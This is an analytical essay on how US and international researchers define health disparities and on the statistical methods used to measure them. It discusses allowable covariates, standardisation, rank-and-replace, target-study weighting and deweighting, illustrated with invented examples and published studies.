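American definitions tend to require less proof about causes. In 2006 the health researcher Paula Braveman defined a disparity as a difference in health, or in "the most important influences on health", that policy could potentially shape and that leaves disadvantaged groups systematically worse off. Her wording appears in the Health Equity Measurement Workgroup's *Definition of Health Disparities* (2018), a staff paper from Oregon. Her definition counts the poor as a disadvantaged group in their own right, alongside racial minorities and women. It also means a difference in housing could be a disparity before anyone becomes ill.

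Braveman later worked on the definition for Healthy People 2020, a ten-year US government programme of health targets. The resulting paper, *Health disparities and health equity* (2011), proposes defining disparities as "systematic, plausibly avoidable health differences adversely affecting socially disadvantaged groups". These differences may reflect social disadvantage, but the definition doesn't require evidence that disadvantage caused them.

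Braveman left out causation for a practical reason. In a passage that Bowleg quotes, she says it would be exceedingly difficult to prove that unjust policies caused a particular difference in health. The effects of social factors often take decades or generations to appear, and people in medicine tend to reject causal evidence that does not come from a randomised trial. Researchers cannot randomly assign families to segregated neighbourhoods and track their health for generations. A definition that required that kind of proof would exclude most of the gaps that concern public health.

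Bowleg thinks this concedes too much. A large body of research already identifies structural racism as a fundamental cause of health differences, and Bowleg argues that treating the randomised trial as the standard of proof dismisses both that research and the testimony of the people affected. Bowleg also objects to the word "disparity" because it can make such differences seem natural. These are good reasons to discuss causes openly, but weaker reasons to make proof of a cause part of the definition, since a researcher can record a gap first and argue about racism afterwards.

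Official US definitions of a health disparity now refer explicitly to disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues compare official definitions and show that Healthy People 2010 included any differences among specific population groups. Healthy People 2020 limited disparities to differences "closely linked with social, economic, and/or environmental disadvantage". Healthy People 2030, the current version, keeps that phrase and adds that the groups affected have "systematically experienced greater obstacles to health" based on characteristics such as race, socioeconomic status, disability or where they live.

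The words "based on" describe which groups qualify, without requiring that group membership or those obstacles caused the particular health difference. Socioeconomic status is also on the list, so poor people qualify as a group whatever their race.

The National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities (NIMHD), which funds much of this research in the United States, has an even simpler definition. *The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) quotes it as "a health difference that adversely affects disadvantaged populations", as measured by at least one health outcome. These outcomes include how common a disease is, how early it starts, premature deaths, health behaviours and symptoms reported by patients. *Social Determinants of Health Factors for Gene–Environment COVID‐19 Research* uses the same definition. It accepts that social, behavioural and genetic factors can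 all produce disparities, but considers social factors the main driver in disadvantaged populations.

The NIMHD definition, unlike Whitehead's, does not require the difference to be avoidable. Black Americans are much more likely than White Americans to be born with sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. This difference fits the NIMHD wording, but Whitehead would probably class it as natural variation. She could still call poor treatment of these patients an inequity.

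American law does not mention causes either. *Principles of Researching Health Disparities in Longitudinal Cohort Studies Enrolling Children* quotes a 2000 act under which a group qualifies as a health disparity population if its overall rate of disease, death or survival shows "a significant disparity" compared with the general population. The director of the NIMHD decides what is significant after consulting the head of another federal agency, whereas Whitehead's definition relies on a moral judgement.

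### Equal health and equal care

Whitehead and Dahlgren's goal for health is to remove all systematic differences between socioeconomic groups by raising the health of those who are worse off. Their goal for health care is to match services to need, which may mean that disadvantaged groups should use more of them.

Suppose 20 of every 100 poor people and 10 of every 100 rich people need a specialist. If 10 of every 100 people in each group see one, this equal use would be a sign of unfair care, because half of the poor people who need a specialist would go without.

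A disparity in health can also exist without a disparity in care. Whitehead and Dahlgren point out that drugs for a chronic disease may work less well for patients who live in bad housing, even if their doctors treat everyone equitably. They also think it would be wrong to pressure people into screening they do not want, provided that cost, distance or some other barrier is not the real reason they stay away. A definition of a health care disparity therefore has to list the acceptable grounds for treating groups differently.

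### How *Unequal Treatment* came to have two meanings

The best-known American list of acceptable grounds comes from *Unequal Treatment* (2003), a report Congress requested from the Institute of Medicine, now part of the National Academies. *Unequal Treatment* counted a racial or ethnic difference in quality of care as a disparity if it was "not due to access-related factors" or to patients' clinical needs, their preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment.

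Taken literally, this definition excludes differences that arise because one group has worse insurance, yet researchers who use it often count them. McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) applied it to mental health services and found larger disparities than other methods did, because they included the effects of mediating factors such as income. *Race/Ethnicity, insurance, income and access to care* attributes to the Institute of Medicine a definition that covers differences "in access or treatment", which makes access one of the things to measure.

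The choice can change the result a great deal. In an invented example, every patient has the same clinical need for stronger blood pressure treatment. In the privileged group 90% have insurance, compared with 70% in the marginalised group. Doctors give the treatment to 60% of insured and 20% of uninsured patients in the privileged group. Because of stereotypes, they give it to only 55% and 15% in the marginalised group. The overall treatment rates are

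$$0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.56$$

in the privileged group and

$$0.7 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.43$$

in the marginalised group. A researcher who sets insurance aside reports a disparity of 5 percentage points, which is the difference between patients with the same insurance status. A researcher who sets aside only need and preferences reports 13.

The narrow reading comes from Congress's 1999 request for a study of differences that known factors such as ability to pay or insurance coverage did not explain. The committee therefore set out to assess quality of care independently of patients' insurance, education and income, and much of the research it relied on had adjusted for such factors.

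The report also supports the broad reading. The committee thought access-related factors were probably the most significant barriers to equitable care, and it called attempts to separate them from quality "an artificial exercise". The National Academies' guidance from 2002 had also described equity as care that "does not vary in quality because of personal characteristics", including socioeconomic status.

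A diagram in *Unequal Treatment* probably did the most to spread the broad reading. It divides the total difference in care into clinical need and appropriateness, patient preferences, the operation of health systems, and discrimination, and counts only the last two as disparity. It has no separate category for access because its caption limits it to populations with equal access to care. A reader who overlooks the caption sees only need and preferences excluded from the disparity, and could easily count insurance as part of how health systems operate. The committee took the diagram from a 2001 work by Gomes and McGuire, and McGuire was also the first author of the 2006 study of mental health services.

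The National Academies report does not clearly separate access from the operation of the health system. One chapter lists geography, income and insurance among the factors to hold constant, but the summary discusses geographic availability as a possible system-level source of disparities. It cites a study that found adequate opioid supplies in a quarter of pharmacies in mostly non-White neighbourhoods and in 72% of those in mostly White ones. The narrow reading fits the wording of the definition better, but the broad one is closer to what the committee considered inequitable.

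The committee's definition counts as a disparity any difference that the listed grounds do not explain, whether or not a directed path from race produced it. The definition is therefore not a causal fairness criterion, although the committee's statement that its focus "extends only to the direct and indirect effects of race and ethnicity" sounds like one.

Jackson and colleagues point out that "not due to" need not be causal. It can mean "not caused by", which involves imagining that patients' health needs are changed until the groups match, or it can mean comparing patients who already have the same needs. Neither approach requires imagining a change in a patient's race. Randomly assigning the race that a doctor perceives, as in experiments with fictitious patients, would remove too much, because it would also equalise income and other factors that belong in the disparity.

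The 2003 committee set insurance aside when defining a disparity, but insurance is one of the main complaints in the National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024). The 2024 committee mostly uses "inequities" instead of "disparities", and it counts inequities in access to care in every setting from primary care to prisons. According to Axios' *Health inequities haven't improved in last two decades, report says* (2024), the committee criticised the lack of universal insurance coverage and the wide differences in what doctors and hospitals receive from Medicare (which mainly covers people over 65), Medicaid (which covers people on low incomes) and commercial insurers. It called these "structural inequities" and recommended that Congress create a way to bring Medicaid payment policies into line with Medicare's.

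Researchers still have to decide what to adjust for in each study. *Payments to Physician Practices* (2025) compares what physicians would receive for the same visit, in the same place and year, if their patients belonged to different racial groups. Its main estimates do not adjust for insurance, but it also reports secondary estimates that do, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes the results.

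### Allowable covariates and the grounds for choosing them

The dispute over *Unequal Treatment* is about which covariates are allowable. Jackson and colleagues define allowable covariates slightly differently for care and for health. For a good such as treatment, an allowable covariate is a morally appropriate basis for deciding who gets it. For health, it is a factor whose unequal distribution does not contribute to worse outcomes in the marginalised group. An analyst adjusts for allowable covariates and counts the contribution of non-allowable ones as part of the disparity.

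Jackson discusses several grounds for making this choice in his work on blood pressure, including whether a trait can be changed. Nobody can change a person's age, sex at birth or genes, so some argue that health differences arising from these traits are not necessarily unfair. This is why researchers commonly adjust for age and sex.

A fifty-year-old patient's childhood income is as fixed as their age. If modifiability were the only criterion, that would be a reason to treat childhood poverty as allowable even where government policy had caused it, which would be an odd conclusion.

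Jackson's second ground, whether society can respond to a factor, avoids this conclusion. A health system cannot change a patient's genes, but researchers can develop cancer drugs for particular genetic profiles. If a marginalised group has worse outcomes because nobody developed or provided a suitable treatment, one can reasonably count the gap as a disparity. The same reasoning applies to childhood poverty, since a clinic or government can address many of its effects in adults. Jackson adds that leaving an innate trait unadjusted works best when the marginalised group is worse off on that trait, because an advantage on it can hide unjust differences.

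A third ground is what Jackson calls the social contract, a society's agreed norms for distributing a good. Under medical ethics, treatment should be clinically appropriate, so a patient's other illnesses can be allowable when a doctor chooses a drug, but income is not. An accepted norm may still deserve scrutiny. For example, doctors often consider a patient's expected social support before listing them for a transplant. If Black patients have less support and are therefore listed less often, a researcher may treat support as non-allowable to study what would happen if they had more of it. Jackson also considers the purpose of the comparison, such as whether an outside body will use it to rank clinics.

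### Age, diabetes and socioeconomic status

Jackson's blood pressure example involves two choices of allowable covariates, one for the gap in blood pressure control six months after the first visit and one for the decision to intensify treatment, which a hypothetical intervention would make fair. His reasoning leads to the following choices.

| Factor | Gap in blood pressure control | Decision to intensify treatment |
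|---|---|---|
| Age | Allowable | Allowable |
| Diabetes at the first visit | Non-allowable | Allowable |
| Socioeconomic status | Non-allowable | Non-allowable |

Age is allowable in measuring the gap because the Black patients are younger, which would otherwise hide part of the gap. Suppose blood pressure stays uncontrolled in 40% of younger White patients and 50% of younger Black patients, and in 60% of older White patients and 70% of older Black patients. The gap is 10 percentage points at either age. But if three quarters of the Black patients and half of the White patients are younger, the overall rates are 55% for Black patients and 50% for White patients, a gap of only 5 points. Age is also allowable for the treatment decision because it is clinically relevant.

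A doctor should take diabetes into account when choosing treatment, so a fair decision may depend on it. But Jackson thinks it is reasonable to treat diabetes as non-allowable when measuring the gap in control, because medicine can respond to it. Adjusting for diabetes would remove from the disparity any worse results caused by a failure to treat diabetic patients equitably.

Socioeconomic status is non-allowable in both columns. It gives doctors no medical reason to withhold treatment, and one can change it or respond to its effects. Jackson warns that an intervention which took it into account would preserve any racial difference in treatment that operates through it. In the invented insurance example, 43% of the marginalised group and 56% of the privileged group receive stronger treatment. Suppose the intervention gives marginalised patients the same chance of treatment as privileged patients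 with the same insurance status. Their treatment rate rises to

$$0.7 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.48,$$

which removes the effect of the doctors' stereotypes but not the effect of insurance. An intervention that ignores insurance raises the rate to 56%.

Researchers may still need data on socioeconomic status to estimate how much treatment lowers blood pressure, because socioeconomic status can affect both treatment and blood pressure. Jackson's method lets them use the data for this estimate without treating socioeconomic status as a fair source of difference.

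### Whether to adjust for income and education

Many published comparisons adjust for income or education. O'Keefe and colleagues object that these factors are closely linked to the social conditions people live in, so adjusting for them may understate or hide the true disparity. If health differences between rich and poor are themselves unjust, as Whitehead and the WHO commission hold, then a racial gap in health is still unfair when it arises through differences in income.

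Bowleg makes a related criticism of a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention table of COVID-19 deaths. A footnote to the table describes race and ethnicity as "risk markers for other underlying conditions", including socioeconomic status and access to health care. Bowleg argues that this leaves out racism as the reason those conditions differ between the groups.

O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study that found equal lung cancer survival among Black and White patients in the US military health system, where both groups have comparable access to cancer care. This suggests that equal access might make survival more equal elsewhere. Statistically adjusting for access in the rest of the country might also make survival look more equal, but it would not improve any patient's care.

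Critics of unadjusted comparisons think these comparisons fail to separate race from class. After *Unequal Treatment* appeared, the president of an association of Black physicians described racism as "a major culprit" in health disparities. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, responded that geography and socioeconomic status help explain the treatment gap. Without adequate controls for both, the essay argued, researchers cannot tell whether patterns of care arise because of race or merely correlate with it.

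An unadjusted gap does not prove that doctors discriminate, because most of it may come from insurance or poverty. It can still count as a disparity under Whitehead's or Braveman's definition, since neither requires doctors to have discriminated. But readers who take "racial disparity" as an accusation against doctors may choose the wrong remedy.

Some people who want more attention to injustice raise another version of the objection. Bowleg argues that the intense focus on race in American public health obscures the role of social class. A single racial gap doesn't measure how poor White patients fare, though they may have similar difficulty getting treatment. Whitehead and Dahlgren recommend analysing ethnic differences by socioeconomic background whenever possible, because the size and causes of these differences tend to vary with social position. They also recommend including ethnicity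 in studies of class wherever ethnic discrimination is marked.

US diabetes figures from 2008 show why it helps to look at both. *Difference in Health Inequity between Two Population Groups* (Moonesinghe, Bouye and Penman-Aguilar, 2014) reports the following percentages of adults with diabetes. "Near poor" means an income between one and three times the official poverty level.

| Income | White adults | Black adults | Difference |
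|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 9.07 | 10.90 | 1.83 |
| Near poor | 8.30 | 8.49 | 0.19 |
| Not poor | 6.03 | 8.39 | 2.36 |
| All adults | 7.14 | 9.46 | 2.32 |

Diabetes is more common among the poor in both racial groups, but the racial difference is about as large among people who are not poor as in the whole population. Seeing both patterns requires looking at race and income together.

Moonesinghe and colleagues define the inequity within each group as the part of the disease rate that would disappear without an unfair and avoidable risk factor, here poverty. This definition requires a cause, but the cause is poverty rather than race. They conclude that poverty accounts for 22.8% of the racial gap in diabetes. However, their calculation uses 1.029% as the share of White adults who are poor, and the figure in their own data is 10.29%. With the correct share, poverty and near-poverty account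 for about 1.0 percentage point of the diabetes rate among White adults and 0.7 among Black adults, so they explain none of the racial gap.

Inherited disadvantage could still be a cause. The figures do not adjust for age, and they record people's current income rather than their family's wealth or the conditions they grew up in. A Black adult who is no longer poor may have been poor as a child, and adjusting for current income would not account for that.

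## How a disparity is measured once allowable factors are chosen

Once researchers have chosen the allowable covariates, they compare the groups as if those covariates had the same distribution in both. This takes simple arithmetic when age is the only allowable covariate. It is harder in health care, where the main allowable covariate is clinical need, because poorer people tend to have more need and income is usually non-allowable. Researchers have proposed several ways to equalise need without also equalising income, and these can produce different estimates of the disparity for the same patients.

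### The standardised difference

Jackson first takes the average outcome at each level of the allowable covariates, separately for each group. He then averages those figures across the levels, using the same weights for both groups, and subtracts one result from the other:

$$\sum_a E[Y \mid R=1, A=a]\,P^*(a) - \sum_a E[Y \mid R=0, A=a]\,P^*(a)$$

Here $P^*(a)$ is the share of people at level $a$ in a standard population, which the researcher chooses.

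In an invented example, age is the only allowable covariate and the outcome is uncontrolled blood pressure.

| | Privileged group | Marginalised group |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled among the young | 20% | 30% |
| Uncontrolled among the old | 40% | 50% |
| Share who are old | 50% | 20% |

The overall rates are

$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.30$$

in the privileged group and

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.34$$

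in the marginalised group. The crude gap is therefore 4 percentage points, although marginalised patients do worse by 10 points at either age. Their youth hides most of the difference. If the marginalised group is the standard population, its own rate stays at 34%, and the privileged group's rate becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.24.$$

The standardised gap is 10 points.

Any other age distribution would also give a gap of 10 points here, because the gap is the same at both ages. The choice of ages would matter if 60% of old marginalised patients had uncontrolled blood pressure, since the gap would then be 10 points among the young and 20 among the old. The standardised gap would be 12 points with the marginalised group's ages and 15 with the privileged group's. The ratio between the two rates can depend on the age distribution even when the difference does not. In the original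 example, the marginalised rate is 1.42 times the privileged rate with the marginalised group's ages (34% against 24%) and 1.33 times with the privileged group's (40% against 30%).

Jackson's 2021 work on blood pressure used the combined population as the standard. *The Target Study* used the Black patients in its data as the standard, so that the rate it reports for Black patients is the one that actually occurred. This choice also makes it easier to meet the overlap requirement, which is that every kind of person in the standard population must exist in both groups. Otherwise, one group has no average to weight for some kinds of people. When the Black patients are the standard, there only need to be White patients like them. A combined standard also requires Black patients like every kind of White patient.

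### Rank-and-replace

Under the broad reading of *Unequal Treatment*, need is an allowable factor and income is not. A common regression analysis ignores this distinction. It predicts care from group, need and income together and reports the remaining difference between groups, which leaves out any difference that arises through income.

A second invented example shows how much that can matter. The table describes 100 people in each group. The chance of seeing a specialist depends on need and income, and it is the same in both groups for people with the same need and income.

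| | Privileged group | Marginalised group | Share who see a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need, poor | 10 | 30 | 50% |
| High need, not poor | 10 | 10 | 70% |
| Low need, poor | 10 | 30 | 10% |
| Low need, not poor | 70 | 30 | 30% |

In each group, 34 people see a specialist, so the crude gap is zero. The gap between people with the same need and income is also zero. But the marginalised group gets no more care even though it has 40 high-need members and the privileged group has 20. Poverty accounts for this, because it lowers a person's chance of seeing a specialist by 20 percentage points, and 60 marginalised people are poor, compared with 20 privileged people.

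McGuire and colleagues introduced a method called rank-and-replace for this problem in their 2006 study of mental health services. It creates an imaginary version of the privileged group that has the marginalised group's need and its own income:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts care from group, need and income.
2. Combine the measures of need into a score, and rank the members of each group by it.
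3. Give each privileged person the score of the marginalised person at the same rank, and leave their income alone.
4. Predict how much care the privileged group would get with these new scores, and compare that with the marginalised group.

In the example, the 20 privileged people with the highest need keep that level of need, another 20 move from low to high need, and nobody's income changes. Since high need raises the chance of seeing a specialist by 40 points, the privileged group's rate rises from 34% to 42%, and the gap is 8 points. This equals the 20-point effect of poverty multiplied by the 40-point difference in poverty rates.

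Cook, McGuire and Meara (2009) say that the imaginary privileged group in such a comparison should have the marginalised group's distribution of need but keep the privileged group's distribution of income. They set no condition on how need and income are related, which lets them avoid most causal assumptions. They also compared rank-and-replace with what they call a combined method. The two gave similar estimates, but rank-and-replace was more sensitive to poor data on socioeconomic status, so they recommend the combined method where such data are limited.

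Poor data on health caused a larger problem. Using less information about health significantly reduced the estimated disparity with every method tried. In the specialist example, a researcher with no data on need would find that 34% of each group sees a specialist and would report no disparity.

Whether a method adjusts for income differences or preserves them also affects estimates from real data. In *Comparing Methods of Racial and Ethnic Disparities Measurement across Different Settings*, Lê Cook, McGuire and Lock (2010) found that methods built to fit the Institute of Medicine's definition gave similar estimates of disparities in health spending, all larger than the estimates from a method that counts only the residual effect of race or ethnicity. Cook, McGuire and Zaslavsky (2012) compared methods using national survey data from 2004–2008 on the use and cost of mental health care, and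 preferred one that fits the Institute's definition.

### Changing health may change income too

In 2008, Naihua Duan and colleagues accepted the aim of this work but objected to the populations it creates. As Jackson and colleagues explain, giving privileged people the need of marginalised people is an intervention on their health, which can have other effects. For example, people who become seriously ill may lose their jobs. A group whose illness doubles while its income stays the same may resemble no group that could exist, and a comparison with it is of doubtful use to policymakers.

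Their alternative starts with the causal relationship between the allowable and non-allowable covariates. If need affects income, the researcher imagines changing the need of the privileged group and lets income respond. With $N$ for the non-allowable covariates, the imaginary group then has the joint distribution

$$P(n \mid R=0, a)\,P(a \mid R=1).$$

The first factor gives people at each level of need the incomes that privileged people at that level actually have. The second sets the distribution of need to match the marginalised group's.

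In the specialist example, half of the high-need privileged people are poor, compared with one in eight of those with low need. Raising the high-need share to 40% therefore raises the poor share from 20% to

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.125 = 0.275.$$

The privileged group's rate becomes 40.5% instead of 42%, so the gap is 6.5 points instead of 8. The gap is smaller because some of the privileged people who fall ill also become poor, and then face the same barrier as poor people in the marginalised group.

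This calculation assumes that illness is the whole reason why high-need privileged people are poorer. If instead poverty causes illness and illness has no effect on income, making privileged people ill would leave their incomes unchanged, and the gap would be 8 points again. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the proposal does not cover cases where health and income affect each other over time. That is a serious limitation because such cases are probably the norm. Bad housing makes people ill, and people lose their jobs because of illness. Duan and colleagues were right that a hypothetical change in health needs a causal account, but that account is hard to establish from a survey that records health and income only once.

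### Sampling people who are already alike

Jackson and colleagues avoid the problem by not changing anyone's health, race, age or need, even hypothetically. They describe a target study that researchers could in principle carry out, and use it to guide the analysis of existing records. In the target study, researchers decide who is eligible and when, which covariates are allowable, and which population is the standard. They then sample people from each group so that the allowable covariates have the same distribution in both, follow them, and compare their outcomes.

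The chance of selecting someone at level $a$ of the allowable covariates in group $r$ is proportional to

$$\frac{P(a \mid \text{standard population})}{P(a \mid R=r)}.$$

Suppose the standard is the marginalised group in the specialist example, and the study can draw from 1,000 privileged people, 200 with high need and 800 with low need. It could take all 200 high-need people and a random 300 of the low-need people, which makes 40% of the sample high-need. About 27.5% of the sample would be poor and 40.5% would see a specialist, so the gap is 6.5 percentage points.

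The target study's result equals the one from Duan's method when need affects income, because both use the same distribution, but the interpretation differs. Duan's figure predicts what would happen if privileged people became sicker, so it is wrong if the assumed causal direction is wrong. The target study's figure describes how existing privileged people with the same mix of need fare, and it is correct whether illness causes poverty, poverty causes illness, or both.

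This method requires overlap and assumes that being selected for the study does not itself alter people's outcomes, but it does not require a list of all the non-allowable factors that contribute to the gap. In practice, researchers usually have existing records instead of a new sample, so they weight the people in those records to match the distribution the sampling would have produced.

Jackson and colleagues applied this to 2015 records from 29 primary care clinics in a health system in the Mid-Atlantic United States. They treated age and sex as allowable because the Black patients were younger on average (59 against 61) and more often women (64% against 57%), and both predict better blood pressure control. They left insurance and neighbourhood disadvantage unadjusted. Blood pressure was uncontrolled in 56% of Black patients and 49% of White patients with the same distribution of age and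 sex. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, was 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 12). They treated each week as a separate study and combined the results using the timing of Black patients' visits, so that seasonal changes in blood pressure could not distort the comparison if the two groups tended to visit at different times of year.

The main analysis covered only patients who had enrolled in an online portal. Enrolment was 31% among Black patients and 43% among White patients, and it was lower among people with Medicaid than among those with private insurance. Such selection can distort a comparison even if nobody is treated differently inside the portal. If Black patients enrol mainly when they have good insurance, while White patients enrol more freely, insurance will differ less between enrolled Black and White patients than between Black and White patients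 overall, and the analysis may miss part of the disparity.

Whether to correct for this depends on the population of interest. A portal manager may want to know about the portal's users, however they came to enrol. Someone interested in the whole health system needs to adjust for who enrols, and can use insurance and other non-allowable covariates to do so without equalising them between the racial groups. Here the adjustment made little difference, and the various corrections gave gaps of 5 to 8 points. The clinics had recorded blood pressure for everyone, so the estimates could also be checked against the rates among patients outside the portal, which were 61% for Black patients and 54% for White patients. The estimates for those patients based on portal users were 57% and 51%, which are somewhat too low but give a similar gap.

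### Whether matching on need alone fits the definition

In 2009, Cook and colleagues concluded that weighting people on need alone does not satisfy the Institute of Medicine's definition, and two other statisticians repeated the point in 2023. They object that the weights also change the income distribution, whereas they read the definition as preserving the full difference in income between the groups. In the specialist example, matching on need raises the share of the privileged group who are poor from 20% to 27.5%.

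Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, agrees and proposes a correction called deweighting. It uses propensity scores, which here are the estimated probabilities that a person with given characteristics belongs to the minority group. Let $e(a,n)$ be that probability given need and socioeconomic status, and $e(n)$ the probability given socioeconomic status alone. With the minority group as the standard, each majority patient gets the weight

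$$\frac{e(a,n)}{1-e(a,n)} \Big/ \frac{e(n)}{1-e(n)}.$$

The first fraction makes the majority group resemble the minority group in both need and status. Dividing by the second fraction undoes the change in status. In the example, 80 privileged people are not poor. Each of the 10 with high need counts twice, and the 70 with low need count as 60, so the weighted total is still 80.

This restores the income distribution, but deweighting equalises need only among people with the same income, so any extra need that accompanies poverty remains. In the example, 30% of the weighted privileged group has high need, compared with 40% of the marginalised group. Choi acknowledges that overall need will generally differ between the groups.

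The table's columns describe the privileged group after each adjustment, and the gap is the difference between that group's rate and the marginalised group's rate of 34%.

| Adjustment | High need | Poor | See a specialist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 34% | 0 |
| Matching need and income | 40% | 60% | 34% | 0 |
| Rank-and-replace | 40% | 20% | 42% | 8 |
| Matching need alone | 40% | 27.5% | 40.5% | 6.5 |
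| Deweighting | 30% | 20% | 38% | 4 |

Only rank-and-replace meets both of Cook and colleagues' conditions, and it does so by creating the population that Duan and colleagues found implausible.

Jackson and colleagues maintain that matching on need alone fits the definition, since "not due to" can also describe a comparison of people who already have the same need. Researchers do sometimes change people's health to make a comparison. For example, they lower the oxygen levels of healthy volunteers to test whether pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, work equally well for different groups. But the early work on the definition drew on studies that simply compared patients with the same need for treatment, and Cook and colleagues had themselves described such studies as consistent with the definition.

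The definition allows both readings, so it cannot settle the matter. Jackson and colleagues have the better argument if the aim is to find out how patients who are equally sick fare. In the example, privileged people with high need are poorer than other privileged people, and a fair sample of them should reflect this. Rank-and-replace is better for someone who wants to count the whole income difference between the two populations and accepts the imaginary group this involves. The dispute may not often change the conclusion. Lê Cook and colleagues found that rank-and-replace and a method based on propensity scores were both precise and adequate in their data.

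### A comparison on intensive care patients

Choi tested several adjustments on the records of 920 Black and 4,460 White intensive care patients. The outcome was whether a patient received right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to measure pressures there. White patients tended to have lower blood pressure, which is a clinical reason for the procedure. They also tended to have higher incomes, with 26% at or above $25,000, compared with 12% of Black patients.

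Without adjustment, Black patients were 1.86 percentage points less likely to get the procedure. The table gives the difference under each adjustment, first with Black patients as the standard population and then with all patients. A negative number means Black patients were less likely to get the procedure.

| Adjustment | Black patients as standard | All patients as standard |
|---|---|---|
| Health, education and income | +1.51 | −0.16 |
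| Health alone | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Deweighting | −0.35 | −2.44 |

With Black patients as the standard, adjusting for education and income reverses the sign of the difference, so Black patients appear more likely to get the procedure. On a strict reading of the definitions of disparity, this is not a disparity, because it does not disadvantage the marginalised group. The choice of standard matters as much as the choice of method. It moves the deweighting estimate from 0.35 to 2.44 points, which is larger than the unadjusted difference.

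None of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the deweighting estimate with Black patients as the standard runs from −4.12 to +3.41, so the data are compatible with a disparity in either direction or none. The comparison shows how the adjustments behave but is poor evidence about how doctors treated these patients. It is also unclear whether the procedure benefited patients. Choi counts less use of it as a disparity because doctors at the time believed it helped, but the original study found that patients who received it had worse survival.

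The last two methods also involve a practical trade-off. Deweighting preserves only the socioeconomic measures the researcher enters, which here were education and income, each in two categories. Weighting on health alone does not deliberately remove any socioeconomic difference, measured or unmeasured, but nobody can check how much the weights have shifted the unmeasured differences.

### Comparison with measures of algorithmic discrimination

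Many researchers in fair prediction define discrimination as the effect of group membership on a decision that does not pass through allowable covariates. Jackson and colleagues call this a direct effect, although it is broader than the effect along $R \rightarrow D$ alone. It includes any effect that passes through a non-allowable covariate, as when race affects income and income affects treatment. Among members of the marginalised group, it can be written as

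$$E[D(1, A(1)) \mid R=1] - E[D(0, A(1)) \mid R=1].$$

$A(1)$ is the value the allowable covariates would have if the person belonged to the marginalised group. The first term is the rate at which these patients are actually treated. The second is the rate at which they would be treated if they belonged to the privileged group but had the same clinical need.

Nobody observes the second term, so researchers have to estimate it from privileged patients. These patients may differ from marginalised ones for reasons that are not effects of race, such as the historical processes $H$ behind inherited poverty. To isolate the effect of race, the analyst has to adjust for $H$. When the graph meets the necessary conditions, the estimate is

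$$\sum_{h,a,n} E[D \mid R=0, n, a, h]\,P(n \mid R=0, a, h)\,P(a, h \mid R=1).$$

If one writes out the same variables for the target study, with the marginalised group as the standard, the privileged group's average is

$$\sum_{h,a,n} E[D \mid R=0, n, a, h]\,P(n, h \mid R=0, a)\,P(a \mid R=1).$$

The two formulas differ in where $h$ appears. The direct-effect measure assigns the privileged group both the need and the history of the marginalised group, whereas the target study assigns it only the need and leaves its history unchanged. Allowable covariates are the factors one equalises between groups, so the direct-effect measure in practice treats $H$ as allowable.

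Suppose, for example, that every patient has the same clinical need, and that segregation placed 60% of marginalised families and 20% of privileged families in districts with poorly funded clinics. Those clinics strengthen treatment for 40% of patients and other clinics do so for 60%, whatever the patient's race. The treatment rates are

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

in the marginalised group and

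$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.56$$

in the privileged group. The target study finds a disparity of 8 points. The direct-effect measure compares patients whose families the same history placed in the same kind of district, and finds zero.

Jackson and colleagues note that treating $H$ as allowable underestimates disparity when the path from history through non-allowable factors disadvantages the marginalised group, as it does here. If that path favoured the group, adjusting for $H$ would make the measured gap larger. An analyst can adjust for $H$ without believing that segregation was fair. A measured disparity of zero is the right answer for someone investigating whether a clinic discriminates, but it does not show that there is no disparity in care.

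Direct effects are also harder to estimate. Suppose discrimination at work lowers a person's income, and low income both causes diabetes and makes treatment less likely. Diabetes is allowable and income is not. To learn how diabetes affects treatment, the analyst must adjust for income, because income influences both. But income is also an effect of race and one of the routes the measure is supposed to capture. The analyst therefore cannot determine the direct effect from the data without further assumptions. The target study compares patients with the same diabetes status, so the analyst does not need to separate these influences. Jackson and colleagues add that methods based on hypothetically changing someone's group assume that the rest of the process would stay the same, which is a strong assumption when the groups are part of how a society is organised.

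However, the target study does not show whether the clinics, their funding or the doctors are responsible for the 8-point gap in the example. Splitting the gap by cause requires stronger causal assumptions than the target study does.

### Adding an intervention to the target study

*Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (Jackson, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines the target study with a hypothetical trial. The study draws the two groups so that they match on the covariates allowable for the outcome, then randomly assigns people to an arm where nothing changes or an arm where an intervention removes the disparity in treatment. The gap between the groups in the first arm is again the standardised difference, and estimating it still requires only overlap and the assumption that selection does not alter outcomes. Estimating the gap in the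 second arm requires further assumptions, including that no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome.

The 2026 design compares treatment among patients who match on the factors allowable for that decision, such as blood pressure at the first visit. Economists have long studied wage gaps with decompositions, which divide a difference between groups into parts associated with each covariate. Those methods typically compare the groups' overall levels of treatment, which can mislead when need differs. If marginalised patients have higher blood pressure, they may get as much treatment in total as privileged patients but less at any given blood pressure. The 2026 design would detect that shortfall.

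The new estimators also relax some statistical assumptions. Many earlier ones required a correct model of how treatment is distributed among each kind of patient, and a mistake in that model could bias the result. The estimators that Jackson and colleagues call "bridging" use specially constructed samples instead. Other estimators in the paper remain accurate when some of their component models are wrong. Analysts can also check the weights before seeing any results, which makes it harder to choose a model because of the disparity it produces.

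## Why the position of socioeconomic status in the causal graph changes the verdict

The size of a measured disparity depends on which covariates a researcher treats as allowable. The result of a causal fairness criterion also depends on whether low socioeconomic status at birth is an effect of race or shares a cause with it. Researchers disagree about which is true, and some doubt that race can have effects.

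### A 13-point gap on two graphs

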